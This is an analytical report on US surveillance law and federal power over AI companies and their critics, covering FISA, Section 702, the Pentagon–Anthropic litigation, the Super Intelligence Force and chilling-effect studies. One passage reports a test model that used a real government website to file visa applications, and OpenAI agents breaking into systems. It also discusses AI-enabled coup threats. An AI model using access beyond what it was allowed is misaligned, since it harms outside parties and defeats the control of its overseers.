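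In December 2019 Horowitz reported 17 significant errors and omissions. The FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved CIA contact and had told the CIA about some of his dealings with Russians. It relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose research Trump's opponents had paid for. When Steele's main source contradicted important parts of those reports, the FBI did not tell the court. An FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a CIA source, and later pleaded guilty. The Justice Department conceded that at least the last two of the four orders were invalid. Prosecutors never charged Page.

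Horowitz also found that the FBI had enough facts to meet the guidelines' low threshold for opening its investigation of the Trump campaign's possible links to Russia. He found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced that decision or the decision to seek surveillance of Page. But he did not get satisfactory explanations for the errors, and he told the Senate that he could not rule out bias as a cause. John Durham, a special counsel appointed by Trump's attorney general, disagreed with Horowitz about the opening of the case. He concluded in 2023 that the FBI had begun a full investigation based on raw, uncorroborated intelligence.

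To find out whether the Page case was unusual, Horowitz's office sampled 29 other applications to surveil Americans, from eight FBI field offices between October 2014 and September 2019. FBI rules required agents to keep a file of documents supporting every factual statement in an application. In March 2020 the office reported that the FBI could not produce this file for four of the 29. Horowitz's office found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all of the other 25, with an average of about 20 per application and a maximum of 65.

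Most of these problems were probably minor. In its own review of the 29 applications, the Justice Department confirmed about 200 errors. It considered only a handful of them material and thought none should have changed the court's decision. In another report in 2021, Horowitz's office counted more than 400 breaches of the fact-checking rules in the same applications. It also found missing or incomplete files for around 180 of the more than 7,000 applications from 2015 to early 2020.

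The FBI made mistakes in sampled applications with no known connection to politics, which makes it more plausible that carelessness caused some of the errors in the Page case. But the auditors compared statements in the 29 applications with their supporting documents, and did not look for favourable facts that agents had left out. Such omissions were the worst problem in the Page applications, and the sample cannot show how often the FBI made them elsewhere.

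In the pseudonymous newsletter *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, Locke Step argues that the Page affair strengthens the case for warrants, because investigators could find the errors only by reading sworn applications. This is convincing as an argument about accountability, but the warrant requirement gave Page little help at the time, since judges approved all four applications and the audit came two years after the surveillance ended.

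Congress tightened the procedure for individual orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2024. According to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the government must now disclose evidence that might clear the target and identify any information that came from political sources. The court must also appoint lawyers to review applications. In 2025 the government used individual FISA orders against about 606 targets, of whom 49 were US persons. In January of that year the court refused one FBI application for lack of probable cause. Agents do not appear to use individual orders for mass surveillance of Americans, but even a total this small could include the head of an important AI company.

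### Searches for Americans in Section 702 data

The FBI's US-person queries have broken the rules on a much larger scale. In an April 2022 opinion, the FISA court described more than 278,000 improper FBI queries, mostly from 2020 and early 2021. One analyst had searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign that he thought foreigners might be trying to influence. Justice Department lawyers found sufficient foreign links for only eight of the search terms. Before 2024, the department's lawyers checked samples of US-person queries to see whether agents had good reason to expect foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. According to ODNI, the law that Congress passed that year requires the lawyers to audit every FBI query within 180 days, and largely ended searches meant only to find evidence of a crime.

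Agents had also searched for people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020 and for suspects in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Poor training and easy access explain this mix of targets better than a partisan campaign does. The FBI required more training and approvals, and its compliance improved. But in 2022 agents still improperly searched for a US senator, a state senator, and a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief.

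CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026) reports that the FBI's count of US-person queries has since fallen sharply. The count fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The Record notes that the 2025 figure covers December 2024 to November 2025. ODNI calls the latest rise slight, although it was 34%.

The share of improper queries seems to have fallen too. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the Inspector General put compliance at 98.6% for the year to April 2025. At that rate, about 100 of the 7,413 queries would have been improper. The Inspector General still would not conclude that the FBI's problems were entirely in the past, partly because its auditing office was understaffed.

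The count of queries is also in doubt. One FBI system let users open a list of the people in contact with a foreign target and pick out one person's messages. The FBI did not record these lookups as queries, so no auditor checked them. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, told CyberScoop that they clearly met the legal definition of a query. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, replied that most would probably have been proper, because the FBI had already justified its access to the wider set of messages. He acknowledged that nobody has the data to be sure.

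The FISA court reportedly sided with the critics in March 2026 but approved another year of collection. By law, the government had until 13 September to release the opinion or a summary of its legal conclusions. According to IBTimes UK, it had done neither by late October, and an appeal had no known result. Senators from both parties on the intelligence committee had asked for publication by May. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of hiding misconduct while it lobbies for the law's renewal. He is a long-standing critic of Section 702, but the missed deadline does not depend on his interpretation.

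Under the 2024 law, the FBI's deputy director must approve queries about elected officials, political candidates and news organisations. As with the rule on sensitive investigations, this requirement protects a chief executive only if he also falls into one of these groups.

### Telephone records of members of Congress

In April 2022 the FBI opened an investigation, code-named Arctic Frost, into efforts to keep Trump in office after he lost the 2020 election. Special Counsel Jack Smith took it over that November. In October 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley released an FBI document showing that investigators had obtained telephone records of eight Republican senators and one Republican congressman for 4 to 7 January 2021. The records gave the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what anyone said. Investigators used grand jury subpoenas, which do not require probable cause, and judges ordered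 telephone companies to keep the subpoenas secret.

Grassley compared the episode to Watergate. Smith's lawyers answered that the subpoenas were lawful and followed department policy. The records had an obvious use, because Trump and his allies had called members of Congress while trying to delay the count of electoral votes. Most of the public information comes from Grassley's releases and Smith's defence of his own work, which are weaker evidence about motive than an inspector general's audit.

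During leak investigations in 2017 and 2018, under Trump, the Justice Department obtained records on two Democratic congressmen and 43 congressional staff members. Investigators sought many of these records simply because the person had received classified information shortly before it appeared in the press. In December 2024, the department's Inspector General reported that he had found no evidence of political motives among the career prosecutors, but warned that such demands could discourage Congress from overseeing the executive branch.

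If the FBI took an AI company leader's call records, it would also learn which members of Congress he spoke to and when, just as the sugar taps revealed a lobbyist's contacts. The legal threshold is low enough that investigators could do this without any improper motive.

Arctic Frost is also the closest recent American case to an investigation of an executive takeover. The FBI opened it about 15 months after Trump left office. Smith dropped the prosecution when Trump won the 2024 election, because the Justice Department does not prosecute a sitting president. An agency that answers to the president is poorly placed to stop him from seizing power, even if it could stop a company leader.

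### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. In April the House had passed a renewal until 2029, but on 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter article *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that seven Republicans joined the Democrats. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218.

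Members of Congress had argued for years about whether the FBI should need a warrant for US-person queries, but a compromise without one had seemed possible. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains that the compromise collapsed when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Pulte was known for using his post to attack people the president saw as enemies. Democrats who normally supported the intelligence agencies refused to renew the law while he was in line for the job. John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, also said the country did not need "a weaponized DNI". These legislators evidently did not expect the 2024 safeguards to hold if the wrong person ran the agencies.

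Collection continues because a transition rule in the 2008 law keeps orders that the FISA court issued before the lapse valid until they expire. The court reportedly approved a one-year authorisation on 17 March 2026, so the government can collect until 17 March 2027. Providers must still comply or risk fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo challenged a similar rule in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law had expired, and the court ordered it to obey. Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in July, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone.

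Congress does not appear to have acted since. On 20 November, Sledge reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted a renewal before the newly elected Congress took office. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but opponents wanted a separate vote on a warrant requirement. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a community news article of 4 December, still described the outcome as open, although its latest information on the negotiations was from 18 November.

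If Congress does not renew the authorisation, the government will generally need an individual FISA order for each target after it expires. But the Congressional Research Service notes that in June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Under such an order, the president would set the terms of surveillance that Congress had not renewed.

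## Federal power over AI companies and their critics since 2025

The limits on wiretaps and files mainly restrict what the government collects in secret. Since 2025, federal officials have mostly pressured AI companies in public, through contracts, presidential orders and investigations. The evidence varies in quality. Judges have ruled on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, and official documents describe some of the new bodies that deal with AI. The criminal case against an OpenAI engineer still consists of allegations, and most public information about the monitoring of AI's critics comes from one magazine.

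### The dispute over Anthropic's terms

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

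In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, replying for the government that the military needs full access to any AI in its sensitive systems, and that control of operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon. This is a reasonable position for an elected government. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon stop using Claude, and there would have been little to object to if it had simply changed suppliers.

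On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that using the act would have treated the company as essential to national security, not as a threat to it.

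Amodei refused in a public statement. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He called the company "radical left" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Within days the Treasury, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission were removing Claude from their systems.

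### The California ruling

Anthropic sued, and Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She did so without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had violated the company's right to due process by imposing the penalties without first giving it a chance to respond. Lin also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the statute he cited, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The statute lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from such systems, but it does not let the Pentagon forbid all its contractors to deal with that supplier.

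Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and the evidence of motive was unusually good. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, dated three days after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model after delivering it to the Pentagon, and the government did not rebut this. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. By April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

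The government had a better argument than the one in Michael's memo. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, reports that its lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware. Hidden loyalties are so worrying for the same reason. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. Anthropic differed only in that officials said they could not trust it, and their reasons were mostly things the company had said.

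### The designation that survived

Lin's ruling did not end the ban, because Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes and her case did not cover the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic had challenged that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. After one of Lin's rulings, Michael correctly posted that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

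In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September, they upheld the designation two to one.

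| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful |
| Retaliation for speech | Proved | Rejected |
| Latest known position | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

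FASCSA covers the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, and held that the statute did not require a bad motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the two judges in the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought that only its actions mattered.

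The judges in Washington also gave the government more benefit of the doubt on the technology than Lin had. Lin had found that the two restrictions on the Pentagon existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude after installation. The majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could, in theory, supply updates.

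Two courts disagree about whether the government retaliated, and the judges did not split exactly along party lines. President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump nominated both judges in the Washington majority, but a Republican president also nominated the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson. Lin's account of the motive is more persuasive because Trump and Hegseth stated their reasons publicly before anyone had written a risk assessment.

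On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that the company argued the majority had stretched a law about hostile foreign actors so that it could apply to any government contractor. The petition also objected to the court's treatment of due process. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority had called the missing procedures harmless because they would not have changed Hegseth's decision. This is a poor test for a political dispute, because an official who has already made up his mind can always say a hearing would have made no difference.

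Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials supported a rehearing. The government opposed it on 18 November, and the court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many, but they are some reason to think the September ruling may not last.

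If the ruling stands, it could weaken one of the main protections against an AI-enabled coup. Forethought and others want companies to build AI systems that refuse to help anyone seize power unlawfully. Under the majority's reading of FASCSA, training a model to refuse military tasks can make its supplier a supply chain risk, whatever the company's motive. A president planning an executive takeover would tell the court that the model was refusing lawful orders, and the judges would be reluctant to second-guess him on national security.

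### Private remarks as evidence of disloyalty

The government hurt Anthropic without needing secret files, and the company says the ban has cost it billions of dollars in business. But officials did use remarks Anthropic's leaders had made in private. In his memo, Michael complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude during military operations. He later explained that one unnamed leader had made a comment to a Pentagon software supplier. Lin could not tell from the record whether the comment was about Claude's reliability, the morality of the operation or something else. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

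During the lawsuit the government also cited a memo that Amodei had sent to his staff on 27 February, which *The Information*, a technology news site, had published. In it, Amodei accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of lying about a deal they had just made, and said Anthropic was out of favour partly because it had not supported Trump. The government's own index dated the article to 4 March, a day after Hegseth made his formal decision, so the memo can hardly have been one of his reasons.

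Amodei's memo reached the government through the press. An agency that monitored his communications could have provided a steady supply of similar material, most of it angry or careless remarks to colleagues. This material would help an official argue that the government could not trust him, even though it would not prove that he was planning a coup. Distrust of him was almost the only argument the government had left in the California case.

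### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. "Super intelligence" is his name for AI in general, and MeriTalk (2026) reports that he has told the executive branch to use the term in official documents. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as Michael, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

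The group held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which would end around 12 February 2027. The group commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on threats to computer networks and infrastructure, biological risks, and "model control and accountability". Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, lead a working group on the voluntary accord that AI company leaders signed at the White House in September. According to the White House, the group did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

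Michael is designing the system through which AI companies will report hacks, breaches and other incidents to the government. He also wrote the memo against Anthropic, which cited the company's statements to the press as a reason to consider it dangerous. Incident reporting depends on companies volunteering embarrassing facts, and they may be less willing to give them to an official who recently used one company's words against it. Giving the job to an independent safety agency would have avoided this problem.

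The September accord relies on the companies to check themselves. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report on an early December meeting between the government and AI companies, says the companies promised to hire outside auditors and set up internal monitoring teams by the end of the year. They also want an independent committee to begin overseeing these teams by 31 January 2027. These measures concern the oversight of AI systems, and no public description of the Super Intelligence Force mentions authority to monitor the private lives of company leaders. However, its chair oversees the agencies that would be able to conduct such monitoring.

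Ferguson, one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, also heads the FTC, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. In September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, which the Force also deals with.

### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, based on an internal memo of 13 October that National Law Review describes in detail. The task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends which kinds of cases prosecutors should pursue, and advises on legislation. Its members include representatives of the FBI and the National Security Division, which handles spying cases. The expected offenders listed in the memo include foreign governments, international criminal groups, and individuals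 and companies that commit fraud or other crimes involving AI.

Two parts of the memo matter most for company leaders. The memo says prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, that they want to open an AI investigation, and again before they seek charges. It also makes the task force the department's main contact with Clayton's group. A department with 93 regional prosecutors' offices has good reason to coordinate such cases, and the memo does not appear to require the task force's approval. But political appointees will be able to learn early that an investigator is interested in the head of an AI company, and they could then encourage a case against a critic or warn an ally.

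The memo's stated purpose includes protecting American AI from foreign theft, and National Law Review expects the task force to slow some investigations down, so the memo should not be read as an order to investigate company leaders. But it does change who learns about the cases. In Hoover's time, the White House usually had to ask the FBI what it knew about a person. The Justice Department now has a formal channel to a White House group led by the intelligence director, although the memo does not specify how much information about individual cases will pass through it.

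### Rogue agents and a hidden microphone

The government has good reasons to pay more attention to AI companies. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form. When the form failed to load, the model found and used the real one on a government website. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems and reached government websites that summer.

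MeriTalk reports that Clayton used the visa case to argue that the government should be "the cop on the beat". He said companies were responsible for what their products did, and that his group was considering mandatory incident reports. The day after the group's first meeting, the NSA and two civilian agencies published voluntary advice for companies on preparing for and responding to such incidents during AI training.

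This is a strong case for inspecting AI systems, but the incidents give little reason to watch the people who run the companies. No one has suggested that Anthropic's leaders wanted the model to apply for visas. An investigator would have learned much less about the cause from Amodei's email than from the records of the test.

The espionage case concerns company leaders more directly. The OpenAI employee whom the FBI arrested in October was an engineer, a Saudi citizen and permanent US resident. Prosecutors allege that he hid a thumb-sized circuit board and microphone, wrapped in toilet paper, in the meeting room that OpenAI's leaders used. According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, OpenAI found the device during a security sweep and alerted the FBI. Prosecutors say the engineer later returned to the room to look for it.

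He faces one charge under a federal law on secret recording, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors say he had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia and that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him for an AI project there. His lawyers say he often bought one-way tickets and that he will fight the charge. A judge denied him bail on 19 October, after the Saudi consulate offered to pay any amount the court set. The FBI was considering an espionage charge, but an official acknowledged that the investigation might produce no further charges. He may have intended to offer the recordings to the Saudi government without being asked, and no court has yet found that he did anything wrong.

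### What protective work can gather

Suppose the microphone recorded some of OpenAI's meetings. To assess the damage, investigators would need to know who was in the room and what they said. They might listen to conversations about products, rival companies, lawsuits and how to deal with the president. The FBI would have a legitimate reason to hear all of this, because the company's leaders would be the victims of the crime. But it would also have recordings of their private discussions without having needed a wiretap order against any of them.

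The FBI's rules would limit how it could use the recordings, but they also require agents to keep most of what they collect. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused material from this case. The FBI also had good reason to investigate Martin Luther King's advisers, and the worst misuse of the recordings from that case came later.

Incident reporting creates a similar problem. Clayton wants "candid and comprehensive" conversations between the government and AI companies about new developments. A good report on a rogue agent would explain who ordered the test, who ignored the warnings and what the chief executive knew. Engineers need this information to prevent another accident, but a hostile official could use it to force out a company leader he disliked, particularly if reporting became mandatory and companies could no longer decide what to leave out.

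A government can reduce this risk by separating the people who protect a company from the people who might punish it. U.S. aviation works somewhat like this. Pilots report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons with the regulator. The current arrangements for AI combine these roles. A single White House group includes the heads of intelligence and consumer protection and the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic. The FBI sits on the task force that is the Justice Department's main contact with that group.

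### Monitoring AI's critics

The government has also begun to watch people who oppose AI. In September 2025 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which directs federal agencies to investigate and disrupt organised political violence. The memorandum associates such violence with opinions including anti-capitalism and "anti-Americanism". It also directs the Internal Revenue Service to ensure that tax-exempt groups are not financing political violence. A similar demand from Nixon's aides in 1969 led the tax agency to create its Special Service Staff.

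WIRED, a technology magazine, later obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centers, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. In an extract published by Information for Practice, *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows*, WIRED describes a national effort, following NSPM-7, to monitor a broad new category of people and activities. The magazine also calls the memorandum an order to target people for their opinions. That slightly overstates the memorandum, which directs agencies to investigate violence and related crimes, but an agent could easily treat the opinions it lists as a reason to look more closely at someone.

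Other outlets add secondhand details. Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming news site, reports that fusion centers monitored lawful protests against data centres and against Elon Musk's role in the government. It also says that a New York police intelligence report used the phrase "anti-tech violent extremism", which does not appear in the public guides to extremism from the FBI or Homeland Security. The site calls the documents leaked, but the Miami Herald says that WIRED got them through public records requests. If the Herald is right, government offices released the documents, which would make their authenticity hard to dispute.

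Police have a duty to investigate people who plan to attack a data centre or an AI researcher, but the label "anti-tech extremism" can be stretched beyond arsonists to include a parent who objects to the noise from a server farm or a scientist who wants to halt AI development. The older term "subversive" expanded in the same way. The monitoring that WIRED describes probably protects AI company leaders more than it threatens them, at least while they are on good terms with the president. A company leader who called for strict limits on AI might end up in the same files as the protesters.

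Intelligence agencies may also become involved in the argument over data centres. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* contains Jay Clayton's written answers from July 2026. The committee's chairman asked him about reports that China, Russia and Iran were stirring up opposition to data centres. Clayton replied that he did not know whether the agencies had any intelligence on this, but he promised to direct them to monitor "agents of foreign propaganda". Foreign governments may well be doing this, and finding their agents is a proper job for counterintelligence. But the CIA's Operation CHAOS, which began with a similar question about antiwar protesters, led the agency to compile files on thousands of Americans.

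The same answers suggest how Clayton might respond to White House pressure. In July 2026 the Manhattan prosecutors' office, which he then led, subpoenaed several *New York Times* reporters over an article about the president's new aircraft. One senator cited an Associated Press report, based on an unnamed source, that the subpoenas followed a White House meeting about the matter. Clayton said his office had followed all proper procedures, but would not say whether he knew of the meeting or had taken part. Another senator asked about the limits on the president's power to label protest movements terrorist organisations. Clayton answered that giving legal advice would not be his job, and promised to protect Americans' rights to free speech.

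### Whether the government is watching company leaders

No public evidence shows that the federal government has covertly monitored the leaders of AI companies for political ends. The court record in the Anthropic case contains no sign of a wiretap, an informant or a secret file on Amodei. In the nearest known case, The Wall Street Journal reported that agencies tracked foreign visitors to Elon Musk over possible foreign influence.

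The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. The government secretly collected Americans' telegrams for about three decades before the public found out, and an agency watching company leaders today would also want to hide it. But the possibility of secrecy is not evidence that a programme exists. The administration may even have had little secret information to use against Anthropic, since officials relied on public statements, a published memo and a comment to a contractor.

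The government could learn a good deal about these people without a wiretap. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that people can expect privacy in their phones' location data. Clayton agreed that the decision applies to intelligence agencies. But data brokers also sell location records. When a senator asked whether the ruling limits what the agencies may buy, Clayton said he would have to review the practice. If the ruling does not limit these purchases, an agency could buy records showing where a chief executive had been, and work out whom he had probably met, without asking a judge.

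### What Congress can do

The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office on 3 January 2027, about six weeks before the Super Intelligence Force is due to finish its work. The majority party in each chamber chooses the committee chairs, who largely decide which officials to question and whether to demand documents. If the president's opponents control a chamber, its committees would be much more likely to ask what the FBI has collected in the OpenAI case, or why the person who wrote the Anthropic memo receives the AI companies' incident reports.

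Even a determined committee would face obstacles. Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force without a statute, so Congress has not defined what the group may do or what it must report. Presidents also often refuse to let White House staff testify. But all four of the group's leaders hold other posts that require Senate confirmation, so Congress can summon them in those roles and attach conditions to their agencies' funding. The executive branch must keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, but officials could argue that a White House group on AI policy does not carry out any. Congress could settle the question by requiring the Force to report any request it makes to an intelligence agency for information about a named American.

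## Surveys and experiments on what surveillance does to people

Surveillance can discourage lawful speech and conduct even if no agency ever uses its files against anyone. This chilling effect is hard to measure, because researchers have to count things that people did not do, and it is hard to challenge in court. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a case about the Army's files on civilians, the Supreme Court held that people could not sue just because they felt inhibited. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, notes that the Court used similar reasoning in 2013 to dismiss a challenge to NSA surveillance, calling the plaintiffs' fears "too speculative". Researchers now have better evidence that such fears change behaviour, although none of it comes from AI companies.

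### Reading and searching after June 2013

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. Some described PRISM, a programme that collected data from large internet companies. The NSA had already been doing this for years, so researchers could compare people's behaviour before and after the public learned about it.

The simplest way to study how surveillance affects people is to ask them. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 22% of American adults said they had changed how they used technology "a great deal" or "somewhat" since the Snowden disclosures. But people misremember what they did, and some may claim to be more careful than they are.

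Penney looked at behaviour instead. He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terms on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The department used the list to monitor social media. The articles received more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney analysed them as an interrupted time series, which fits one trend to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

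Views = b0 + b1 × (months since start) + b2 × (1 after June 2013, otherwise 0) + b3 × (months since June 2013)

The number b2 measures the immediate jump or fall, and b3 measures any change in the monthly trend. Penney found an immediate fall of about 30%. Two wars in Gaza had greatly increased traffic to the article on Hamas, and without that article the fall was just under 25%. Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped by about 15% that month, so fear of surveillance might explain about ten percentage points of the fall.

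Penney then compared the 30 articles most likely to worry readers with articles on less sensitive subjects. Views of the worrying articles fell by about 26%, but views of articles about domestic security agencies also fell, by about 19%. He describes the second fall as statistically insignificant, although his table gives it a p-value of 0.01, which would normally count as significant. When he corrected for each month's traffic tending to resemble the previous month's, the falls were 25% and 7%. Views of articles about infrastructure fell by only 2%. A chilling effect is plausible, but its estimated size depends a good deal on the statistical model.

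The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Monthly views went from growing by about 41,000 each month to shrinking by about 26,000 when the Hamas article was excluded, but the change in trend was not statistically significant when it was included. Penney also could not tell which countries the readers were in, or whether they had found the same information elsewhere.

Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015) used Google data from 11 countries on 282 search terms, some from Homeland Security lists. Independent raters judged how sensitive each term was. After the Snowden disclosures, people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the American government. Penney puts the fall at about 5%. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker says she had not expected to find an effect, but her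 co-author, who runs an advocacy group, had thought there might be one.

The Google and Wikipedia studies support each other less than they seem to, because they studied the same event and took terms from the same department. The disclosures also reached everyone at once, so neither study could include a group that had not been exposed to them.

Most people had little to fear from looking up terrorism. Penney asked 415 internet users to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to get into trouble for reading about each topic in his study, and the average was 1.95. When he asked whether they would avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring them, the average was 2.62, still below the midpoint of 3. An engineer who looks up the law on coups while the FBI is investigating her employer would have much more reason to worry.

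### Speaking up in a minority

People who believe that most others disagree with them are less likely to say what they think, a pattern known as the spiral of silence. Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* describes her experiment, published in 2016, on how government monitoring affects this pattern. Stoycheff first reminded some of the 255 adults in the study, chosen at random, that the government monitors online activity. She then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State, and asked how willing they would be to comment on it or share it and what they thought other Americans believed.

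The reminder made people less willing to speak if they thought they were in the minority, mainly when they also considered the surveillance justified. This matters for AI companies, where many staff might think the government has good reason to watch their employer.

Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than a survey, but the sample was small and the experiment covered only one political issue. Stoycheff measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. Her main result also depended on a particular combination of opinions, and such findings often weaken or disappear when other researchers repeat the study with more people.

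### The long-run effects of Stasi informers

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. In the 1980s it had about 142,000 of these informers, or 0.84% of the population. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, 2019) asked whether people from places with more informers were worse off after Germany reunified in 1990.

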